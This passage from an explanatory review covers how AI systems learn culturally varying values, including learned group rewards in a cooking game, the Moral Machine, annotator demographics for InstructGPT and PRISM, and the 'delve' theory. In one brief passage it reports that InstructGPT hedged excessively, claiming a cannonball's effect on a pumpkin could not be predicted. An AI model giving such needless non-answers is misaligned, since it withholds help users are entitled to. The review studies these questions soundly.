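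The difference between countries may not reflect a stereotype about who is free to choose, because each country's scenarios involved different customs. An American scenario was about how much to tip, while an Afghan one was about covering one's hair, and a model might treat those customs differently wherever they took place. Age and gender varied within the same scenario, so their smaller effects are not directly comparable with the effect of country.

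The nationality of the person acting is a better test, because it varied while the scenario stayed the same. Models gave Western visitors to the Middle East more freedom than local people. Part of this difference is ordinary tolerance of outsiders, and models were generally strictest with people who were in their own country. But a system that reasons this way could attribute the same late evening at work to enjoyment if the employee is Australian and to duty if Bangladeshi, without any evidence about either employee.

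For a human comparison, Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. The country in the scenario was the strongest predictor of their answers too, so sensitivity to country is not in itself a fault in the models. But the human sample included none of the five countries where Llama's answers deferred most to custom, so the study can't show whether those answers were accurate.

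People agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. This may be because they know that local customs are negotiable, or because they have simpler ideas about foreigners. The models were poor at matching how much people disagreed. GPT matched the majority's choice more often than any other model, but the correlation between how much its answers varied and how much people's did was only 0.24, and that was the highest of any model. Telling a model to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender did not reliably help. It brought OLMo's and Qwen's answers closer to the proportions in which people chose custom or preference, but moved DeepSeek's further away.

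## Learning a separate reward for each group: a kitchen game and the Moral Machine

Engineers can learn a reward function from how a group's members behave, instead of asking a language model how they would act. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried this with White and Latino residents of the United States, who played an online cooking game in which they lost points by helping another player. The two groups played differently, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produced a more generous agent from one group's play than from the other's, though it is less clear that the players themselves differed in generosity.

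### The kitchen game

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef 10 points. The chef on the left stands near the onions, while the chef on the right has to walk far for each one. The chef on the left can leave an onion on a bridge between the two halves for the other chef, but loses cooking time by doing so.

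The 190 White and 110 Latino participants played the first round on the left. They did not know that the other chef was a bot. Whenever the bot walked past the bridge empty-handed, it put an exclamation mark there. White participants gave away an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, while Latino participants gave away 0.24. Oliveira and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, based on research that describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist.

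In the second round the participants moved to the right, where half of them met a bot that gave them onions and half met one that never did. When they returned to the left for a third round, those who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others had hardly changed. The White and Latino groups no longer differed significantly. Because one minute with a helpful partner changed how much people shared, a reward function fitted to the first round could be out of date by the third.

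### From play to reward weights

Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on the first round only. They cut the play into 2,958 short sequences, each of which began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player dropped it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended at the bridge. Eighteen numbers described each moment of play, including the chef's position relative to the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. The researchers then ran the same procedure separately for each group:

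1. Start with a small neural network that turns the 18 numbers into a reward.
2. Train an agent to collect as much of that reward as it can.
3. Compare how often the agent and the human players reach each state of the game.
4. Raise the reward of states that the humans reached more often, lower the reward of states that the agent reached more often, and return to step 2.

This is a neural-network version of the method used to learn a single "collective utility function" for Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, but it learns a separate function for each group.

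Both reward functions put a high value on onions in the player's own pot. If an onion there is worth 1, the other chef having an onion is worth 0.08 in the function learned from White players and 0.27 in the one learned from Latino players. The agent that learned from Latino players also got more reward for sharing, relative to cooking, than the agent that learned from White players. The same was true in six redesigned kitchens, where sharing was quicker than cooking in some and slower in others. But no people played in the new kitchens, so the test did not measure whether the agents still matched the groups they had learned from.

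The last test used a different task, in which an agent with a regular salary decides at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent, while both face unpredictable bills. Oliveira and colleagues matched the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and kept the weights of 0.08 and 0.27. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

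Suppose one donated unit keeps the poorer agent solvent for one more step. If the gift later leaves the donor with nothing for a step, the donor loses the reward of 1 for having money and receives the penalty of 1. With these weights, giving is worthwhile for the first agent if the chance of this is below 4%, and for the second if it is below 13.5%. In the simulations, the second agent did donate more often. Nobody has given the task to White and Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues say that if people behaved differently from the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They mention a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently once the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

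### Other explanations for the same play

The procedure applied the same human model to both groups, so anything else that made one group share more would also have appeared as a higher value on the other chef's onions.

A group may seem more generous only because it plays more carelessly. Suppose one group gives away 12% of its onions and another gives away 20%. If both groups have a β of 1, the Boltzmann rule implies that the first prefers its own pot by 2.0 and the second by only 1.4, so the second seems to care more about the other chef. But the second group would also give away 20% if it preferred its own pot by 2.0 and had a β of 0.7. Sharing was the rarer choice in this game, and random errors make a rare choice more common.

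Skill could have a similar effect. A player who gives away one onion scores 0.25 if they deliver four soups, but 0.5 if they deliver two. Players who concentrated on their own side may have missed the exclamation mark. Others may have guessed that the second chef was a bot and seen no point in helping it. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about the other chef. They also paid everyone $2 regardless of performance, so a player who didn't care about points lost nothing by sharing. They accept that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and suggest paying people per soup.

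The White sample also had a larger share of women (78%, compared with 52% of the Latino sample), and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues' appendix gives the effect of gender as "about 10%" and as double the effect of cultural group, which could mean either 0.1 or 0.2 onions per soup. The larger share of men in the Latino sample would then account for about a quarter or a half of the gap, respectively. The paper reports that the groups still differed significantly after controlling for gender, age and politics. But it doesn't describe adjusting the sequences that trained the agents for these factors, so some of the difference between the "White" and "Latino" agents may be a difference between women and men.

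The Latino players may still have been more generous, but the learned weights add no evidence that they were, because IRL would have produced much the same weights from any of these causes.

### When an average becomes a stereotype

Even if the whole gap reflects generosity, we can infer little from it about any one player. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) note that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variance in sharing. Their test comparing the two groups implies that group alone explained about 4%. If we knew whether a player was White or Latino, our typical error in guessing how much they shared would be about 2% smaller.

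The averages may not describe a typical member either. The standard deviations were 0.21 for White players and 0.28 for Latino players, each larger than that group's average. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, a minority of very generous players probably pulled each average up.

Oliveira and colleagues make a reasonable case for agents that adapt to culture. Norms differ between communities, so a system with one set of norms will fit some communities badly. A child learns local norms by watching people and can keep up as those norms change. A learned reward function can also guide an agent in situations it has never observed, and engineers can inspect its weights more easily than those of a large language model.

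The objection is that a group's average becomes a stereotype when a system applies it to individuals. Suppose a charity used the two reward functions to suggest donations on its website. It would suggest larger donations to Latino visitors than to White visitors, even to Latino visitors who rarely give. If people tend to give the suggested amount, their donations would seem to confirm the stereotype.

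Oliveira and colleagues raise the related worries that an agent could learn a community's prejudices and that a fraudster could use one to imitate someone's culture and gain their trust. They propose filters that monitor what the agent learns and block discriminatory behaviour. A filter might not catch the charity's website, where each suggestion would look harmless and the unfairness would lie in how suggestions differ between visitors.

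The objection is stronger against the experiment than against the proposal behind it. A child learns from the people nearby, whatever their ethnicity, and an agent could do the same in a particular office or neighbourhood without labelling anyone. The experiment instead grouped people by a census-style label, and its "Latino" category included anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there.

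### Nine preferences from millions of car accidents

The Moral Machine collected judgments instead of behaviour, and on a far larger scale. From 2016, this website asked visitors whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in nine ways, such as their number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

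For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. The difference for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06.

They repeated this for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and then grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

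- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern one, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule

The differences between the clusters were mostly of degree. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

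The clusters partly match the cultural zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups, the same as the number of zones, 59% of countries belonged to the most common zone in their group. The share was much lower for random groupings. Some placements were still surprising, with Sri Lanka alongside Norway and Sweden, and Vietnam alongside the United Kingdom and the United States.

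Unlike IRL, this method needs no assumption about how wants turn into choices. But it measures only choices, so it can't distinguish a weak preference from careless clicking. Visitors who opened the written description of an accident showed stronger preferences than those who saw only the pictures, which suggests that attention matters. Carelessness alone can't explain the clusters, however, because it would weaken all nine preferences in a country, and the Southern countries had some stronger preferences and some weaker ones.

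### Who volunteered, and what they could choose

About 70% of the respondents were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match the census on age, sex, income and education, and found that only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is reassuring about the American results, provided that participants resemble non-participants with the same four characteristics. The researchers did not reweight the data for the other 129 countries.

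Self-selection could also produce an apparent cultural difference. Visitors from more unequal countries were more inclined to spare people of high status, perhaps because they have absorbed the inequality around them. Awad and colleagues point out that high-status people were over-represented in the sample, especially in unequal countries, and may instead have been protecting people like themselves.

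Another problem is that visitors had to choose who died, and could not say that age or status should make no difference. The figure of 0.49 for age would arise if everyone leaned towards sparing the young, but also if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% chose at random. In the second case, a slight majority would reject the principle of favouring the young, which the data seem to support. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected that principle in 2017, when it said that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age.

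The size and ranking of the preferences also depend partly on which accidents the designers chose to show. The main analysis always set young against old and men against women, and never compared two similar groups. Awad and colleagues estimate that adding such comparisons, with equal weight, would halve five of the nine effects, including age, and increase three others, including crossing legally. The age effect would fall to about 0.25, and age would probably then matter less than crossing legally.

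Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers, and they never proposed that cars should simply follow the results.

### Building one rule from everyone's choices

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to automate the decision, using about 18 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million people, an average of about 14 each. The system learns a model of each voter and combines these into a single model of society. When a car faces an accident that it has no technical or legal way to resolve, the system predicts how everyone would rank the options and holds a vote.

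Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most of the common rules pick the same option, the one with the highest typical score, if the combined model is the Boltzmann rule extended to full rankings or a similar model with bell-shaped noise. This makes the car's decision easy to compute, but the result holds because such a model represents voters as noisy copies of one typical voter.

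The system also does not account for who the voters are, so a country's influence depends on how many of its people visited the website. In Awad and colleagues' data, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. For example, two hypothetical countries might disagree about whether a car should swerve in an accident. Country A has 50 million people, 400,000 of whom took part, and 60% of those participants want the car to swerve. Country B has 200 million people, 1,000 of whom took part, and 30% of those participants want it to swerve.

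| How the countries are weighted | Country B's weight | Support for swerving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of participants | 0.2% | 59.9% | Swerve |
| Equally | 50% | 45% | Stay |
| By population | 80% | 36% | Stay |

Awad and colleagues consider all three weightings defensible but open to criticism. Weighting countries equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as China, and weighting them by population lets a few large countries dominate. Their worldwide results use the first of the three, which is easy to adopt without noticing because it requires no decision about fairness. Even within one country, a single rule would follow the majority on every accident of a given kind. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the argument that pooling cancels out individuals' moral mistakes, but pooling also cancels out minority views that are not mistakes.

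Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, modelled individuals and groups separately. Each person has a set of weights on features such as "young", "female" or "doctor". These weights vary around a group average, and the model learns the individual weights, the average and the spread together. A person's weights determine the rewards for swerving and staying. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a β of 1 for everyone, so careless visitors would still appear to have weak values.

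The model partly addresses the stereotyping objection because it uses the group average only as a first guess. In the kitchen game, it would start by predicting 0.24 onions per soup for a Latino player and 0.14 for a White one. Suppose one round of play is as informative about a person as the group average is. The group average would then count for half of the prediction after one round and a tenth after nine. After nine rounds of identical behavior, the predictions for a Latino and a White player would be only 0.01 apart. A system that interacts with each user only once would not collect that much data, and its first guess would still be a stereotype.

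Kim and colleagues tested the model on visitors who had each judged 13 accidents, using eight judgments to predict the other five. It predicted better than a model that gave everyone the same weights and better than one that treated each person in isolation. Its accuracy improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people. But they drew these people at random from across the website and treated them as a single group. The test shows that other people's answers help predict a person's own, but it gives no evidence that those people need to come from the same country.

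## Who supplied the feedback: from InstructGPT to PRISM

Visitors to the Moral Machine volunteered and answered as they pleased, whereas most people who compare chatbot answers are paid and follow written instructions, often after passing a test. Developers described some of these annotators between 2020 and 2023, but those descriptions cover models the developers have since replaced.

### What the early records show

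OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the results of a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. The percentages for nationality fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

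Most of those who replied did not come from WEIRD societies, although they were unusually young and educated. There is no such information about the other half of the team. The survey's ethnic categories were also rough. Ten people described themselves as Southeast Asian, but only four came from a Southeast Asian country. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest one.

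Other projects recruited quite different people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier team of OpenAI annotators as varied but more likely to be White and American. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that all the annotators for DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were White.

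Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Each of them contributed 4% on average, so one person's habits could affect the data more than a whole nationality does.

OpenAssistant, a project that the German non-profit LAION started in 2022, took the opposite approach. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over 13,000 volunteers contributed, working in 35 languages. But only 270 people answered the survey in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), and they were mostly men. The organisers advertised it on the project's Discord server and expected active contributors to be more likely to reply. Many volunteers and languages don't guarantee much variety among the people who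 do most of the work.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested and set others aside.

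We can infer little about any one country from the 80% agreement rate, because the same figure would result if the American third agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%. The model that did the ranking had learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec.

OpenAI made the participants' input public at the time. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a further dataset built from the same study, which OpenAI released in January 2026. It contains criteria for a good answer, all rated by participants and some written by them. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while the core version keeps up to four per prompt, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request for the Islamic context that explains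 why people there accept the practice, and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version has neither, but it does require the answer to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their participant pool.

These participants advised OpenAI on its rules, but OpenAI did not say in its 2025 account who supplies the comparisons that train its models. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, complain that all the major technology companies obscure how they collect feedback and that many feedback datasets are not public. Outsiders therefore generally can't tell how many people do this work for a current commercial model, where they live, what instructions they follow or how the company screens them. Language models may make some of the comparisons,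 since developers also use them to judge answers. Whoever writes the judging model's prompt then has more influence over the choice of values.

### Values, instructions and screening

The feedback depends on the annotators' own values, and also on which annotators the developer hires and what it tells them to reward. Even a complete list of the annotators' nationalities would therefore not show whose values the feedback reflects.

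InstructGPT shows how much instructions can matter. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks for a persuasive essay claiming that vaccines cause autism, a contractor following the first instruction should rank a well-written essay above a refusal, and the same contractor following the second should rank the refusal higher. A reward model would learn opposite preferences from the two rankings, even though the contractor's values have not changed.

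The researchers also told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. An observer who knew only the contractors' nationalities might have attributed the hedging to Filipino or Bangladeshi politeness.

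Screening changes who is in the data but not necessarily their nationalities, so its effect is harder to see. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of sensitive texts and ranked some answers themselves, then checked how often each candidate agreed with them. The cutoff was about 75% on both tests, applied flexibly. The researchers also scored candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for.

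Half the candidates from one country might agree with the researchers on 80% of rankings, and the other half on 70%. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, about 80% of the first group would then pass, compared with 42% of the second. The first group would make up about two thirds of those hired, up from half of those who applied, but a table of nationalities would not show the change.

Anthropic's researchers judged their most prolific crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not on whether the workers agreed with them about which answers were helpful or harmful. This probably favoured fluent writers of English, but it put less direct pressure on workers to share the researchers' opinions.

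OpenAI tested its model on contractors it had not screened. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, against 73%). OpenAI also divided the contractors who supplied its training data into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors in those four groups and 70% of the choices made by contractors in the fifth.

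Screening therefore seems to have made little difference to general judgments of quality. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions, and people with very different values could agree that this was bad. Screening would be more likely to matter on contested questions, which these figures do not separate from the rest.

### PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) removed most of the influence of instructions and screening by not telling participants what makes a good answer or testing whether they agreed with the researchers. They also linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

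In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The samples in the United Kingdom and the United States each had at least 300 people and roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas meant to give each world region similar numbers.

PRISM asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something the participant valued, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four language models, from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated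 answers.

These ratings still reflect more than people's values. People use sliders differently, which some newer methods try to correct for, and they could favour only responses that the 21 models produced.

People in every other region were less likely than Americans to ask about abortion. Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between a person's identity and their topics were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. Still, people from different backgrounds mostly asked about similar things. When they asked the same question, such as whether God exists, they differed in which answers they liked.

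Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using a method related to Google's original ranking of web pages. The method can be pictured as a person moving from model to model, who is more likely to move to a model that usually beats the current one. The models where this person would spend the most time rank highest. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa.

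These shifts may make the regions look more different than they are. The order of the leading models also varied between random samples of 100 people, and a model can move several places if its neighbours have similar scores. What people talked about affected the rankings too. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation before ranking the models, but participants still chose their own questions.

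Kirk and colleagues also examined how letting one group choose a model affects people who have no say. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how everyone else had rated that model. When only men chose, the sample as a whole tended to be worse off than when a representative group of the same size chose. When only White participants chose, average ratings across the sample were slightly better, but non-White participants were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen.

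The dataset still skews White, Western and educated, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, and the British and American samples account for at least 40% of participants. Prolific's other workers are mostly in Europe and North America, so the pools of potential participants in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East were much smaller. Most regions in the dataset contain only a few countries. "Africa" in the rankings therefore means English-speaking online workers from some African countries, and people who speak no English are missing from every region.

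### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

PRISM's participants rated whole answers, but a popular theory is that annotators' nationality affects even a model's choice of single words. Between 2020 and 2024, "delves" became almost 70 times as common in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) attributes such increases to scientists writing with language models. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers had passed it on to the models while training them.

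Hern's explanation depends on three claims:

- Nigerians use "delve" unusually often.
- Models overuse such words because of human feedback.
- African annotators reward these words more than annotators elsewhere would.

The evidence on Nigerian usage mostly goes against Hern's claim. Juzek and Ward searched samples of several national varieties of English and found none in which ChatGPT's characteristic words were especially common. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top.

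Neither search is decisive. Most of Juzek and Ward's samples were about a million words, and "delve into" appeared in the news only about 1.5 times per million words before 2023, so a sample that size might contain it once or twice. The news collection runs from 2010 to the present, so some of its recent articles may use the word because of ChatGPT. News also differs from business English. Still, neither search supports Hern's claim about Nigeria.

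The role of feedback has better support. Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. One was the raw language model, and the other had been trained further, including on human preferences. The second used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Other parts of the further training could have contributed, but Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause.

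They have also tested whether people like these words. In the 2024 study, 201 people in India compared abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without them. Participants showed no clear preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI.

For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them African. This time they left out any text containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words. Participants chose the abstract with more of the remaining AI-favoured words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.1, but training might still amplify a small preference if it is consistent.

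Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but that result depends on treating all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their second analysis accounts for each person rating many pairs, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split remains plausible. They also had no comparison group from Europe or North America, so even a solid preference might not have been specific to African annotators. Annotators anywhere might use impressive vocabulary as a quick sign of quality when skimming unfamiliar text.

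Other researchers found that Llama 2 used fewer contractions after further training, which they connect with the formal style that Nigerian speakers prefer. This is suggestive, but formal English avoids contractions in most countries.

African annotators may not reward African usage. Ugwuanyi argues that developers typically tell annotators to reward correctness and consistency, which in practice favours standard American or British English. If so, the instructions could suppress the habits that, according to the theory, annotators passed on. The theory, or at least the suspicion of "delve", also harms writers. When the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign students already face suspicion of cheating.

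### Can neutral feedback carry national opinions?

Annotators might pass on opinions as well as vocabulary. If people from one country share habits of style that go along with their opinions, a model might pick up the opinions even from feedback on recipes or travel. An earlier experiment makes this more plausible. Researchers trained a language model to like owls, and another model picked up the preference from lists of numbers that the first had produced.

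Researchers tested the idea with PRISM's ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico.

1. They kept only the unguided conversations, which left out those that participants had begun as discussions of values or controversies.
2. For each country they made about 600 pairs, each with a participant's highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to the same message.
3. They used direct preference optimisation to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, each on one country's pairs.
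4. They gave each copy questions from international opinion surveys, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible replies with how people in each country had answered. A score of 1 meant a perfect match.

If opinions had carried over, each copy should have matched its own country best. The British and American copies matched their own countries slightly better than the other three, by about 0.02. The Chilean copy matched Chile worse than the others by 0.03, and the Mexican copy matched Mexico worse by nearly 0.02. None of these differences was statistically reliable.

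Even the small British and American advantages are probably not transfer, because all four copies scored higher on American and British opinion than on Chilean or Mexican opinion. A fairer test compares the copies on the same country's opinion. On Chilean opinion, the copy trained on British feedback did very slightly better than the one trained on Chilean feedback.

Style carried over a little, if at all. The researchers compared 290 texts by the American and British copies on 22 features and found reliable differences in three. The American copy's texts had more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British copy's texts had more questions. A program that used all 22 features to predict which copy had written a text was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

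This is evidence against a strong effect, but the test could easily have missed a weak one. Six hundred pairs is very little feedback, and a larger model might pick up subtler patterns. The Chilean and Mexican raters were English-speaking online workers, who may have had more in common with the British and American raters than with many of their compatriots. The experiment also deliberately left out the conversations about values and controversies, where national differences in feedback would be easiest to learn.

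The four copies scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on every country, whichever country's data they were trained on. The surveys had fewer usable questions for Chile and Mexico, which may partly explain the lower scores there. The simplest explanation for the copies' similarity is that training left their answers mostly the same as those of the model they all started from.

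## Which answers people are offered: the Community Alignment study

Even when researchers recruit annotators carefully, the feedback depends on the options those annotators see. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is so dull that the shopper never notices it. A system that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

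Freedman and colleagues call this choice-set misspecification, meaning that the system is wrong about which options the person had. To find out which errors do the most harm, they simulated a person crossing grids with patches of lava. The person took the best route from one list, and the system interpreted that choice using a different list. They then measured regret, the reward the system lost by acting on what it inferred from the wrong list instead of the right one.

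Most errors made no difference, and the median regret was zero for every kind. The worst results, with a mean regret of 2.06, came when the system's list included an ideal route that the person could not take and left out some routes that they could. Mean regret was only 0.23 when the list included the ideal route and all of the person's real options. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were 24 trials of each kind and a few very bad outcomes produced most of the regret.

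The disasters happened because the person's choice could be the worst route on the system's list. Someone who has only two bad routes to choose from takes the one with slightly less lava. If the system's list includes that route and several better ones but leaves out the other bad one, the person appears to prefer lava, and the system learns the opposite of what they want. The same thing happens with the peanut shopper, whose packet was the worse of the two on the system's list.

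Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list of options. This makes the worst kind of error less likely, but it would not help the shopper, because the system's list is already too long. A system designed where every shop takes cards could make the same mistake in a town where none does, and infer from each cash payment that the buyer dislikes cards.

### Preferences that the options never test

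With chatbot answers, engineers do know the choice set, but the answers in it may be too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four of the model's replies are secular, annotators can't show which kind they prefer.

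The Bradley–Terry formula shows why a better training method would not solve this. Suppose an answer's reward is q + w · t, where t is how traditional the answer is, w is how much the person likes that, and q covers everything else. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B + w · (t_A − t_B)))].

If A and B are equally traditional, t_A − t_B is zero and w drops out. A devout person with a w of 2 and a firmly secular person with a w of −2 then choose A with the same probability. Collecting more such comparisons, or recruiting annotators from more countries, would not distinguish them. One comparison between a spiritual reply (t = 1) and an equally good secular one (t = 0) would be far more informative, because the devout person picks the spiritual reply 88% of the time and the secular person picks it 12% of the time.

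A system could still learn about w from other evidence, such as a written comment that every reply ignored religion. Without such evidence, any leaning the reward model has on religion must come from something other than the annotators' choices.

### A survey in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether ordinary chatbot answers are this narrow. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample was also representative by race.

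The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a catchy headline about a holiday in Miami, and each participant saw 20 of them. Each prompt came with four short answers, all generated by Meta's Llama 3.3. One was the model's default answer. To get the other three, the researchers asked Llama for a varied set of answers and picked by hand two that took opposite sides on some value and one that was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, that value was one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Professional translators put everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

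A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival-oriented one. The researchers averaged these scores on each axis. In every country the averages clustered around 0.5, but many people were well above or below it on both axes.

Then 21 language models answered the same prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular, or more oriented to self-expression, than the balanced answer that people had seen. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular and self-expression ends of the two axes. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each axis and found that only 41% of participants scored at least that high on both.

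This figure probably makes the models look further from people than they are, for two reasons:

- The main analysis leaves out every occasion when a participant chose Llama's default answer. That was 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, where random picking would give 25%. When Zhang and colleagues put these choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though they stayed evenly spread between traditional and secular.
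- GPT-4o could declare a tie only if it found both verdicts equally probable. A model whose answers were always slightly more secular than the balanced one would therefore score close to 1, while a person who always chose the balanced answer would score 0.5.

A second measurement is more convincing because it does not depend on the participants' scores. Annotators usually see at most four answers to a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four answers that a model had written independently. They report that in 60–80% of cases the set included no traditional answer, or no survival-oriented one. Averaged across models, traditional answers were missing from 85% of sets, which is above that range, and survival-oriented ones from 70%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

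The models' answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. When asked in English to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote an introduction praising Wikipedia's inclusivity and role in civic engagement. In Hindi, its introduction emphasised that Wikipedia is free and saves time. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

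### Asking for four different answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. Instead of running the model four times, they prompt it once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

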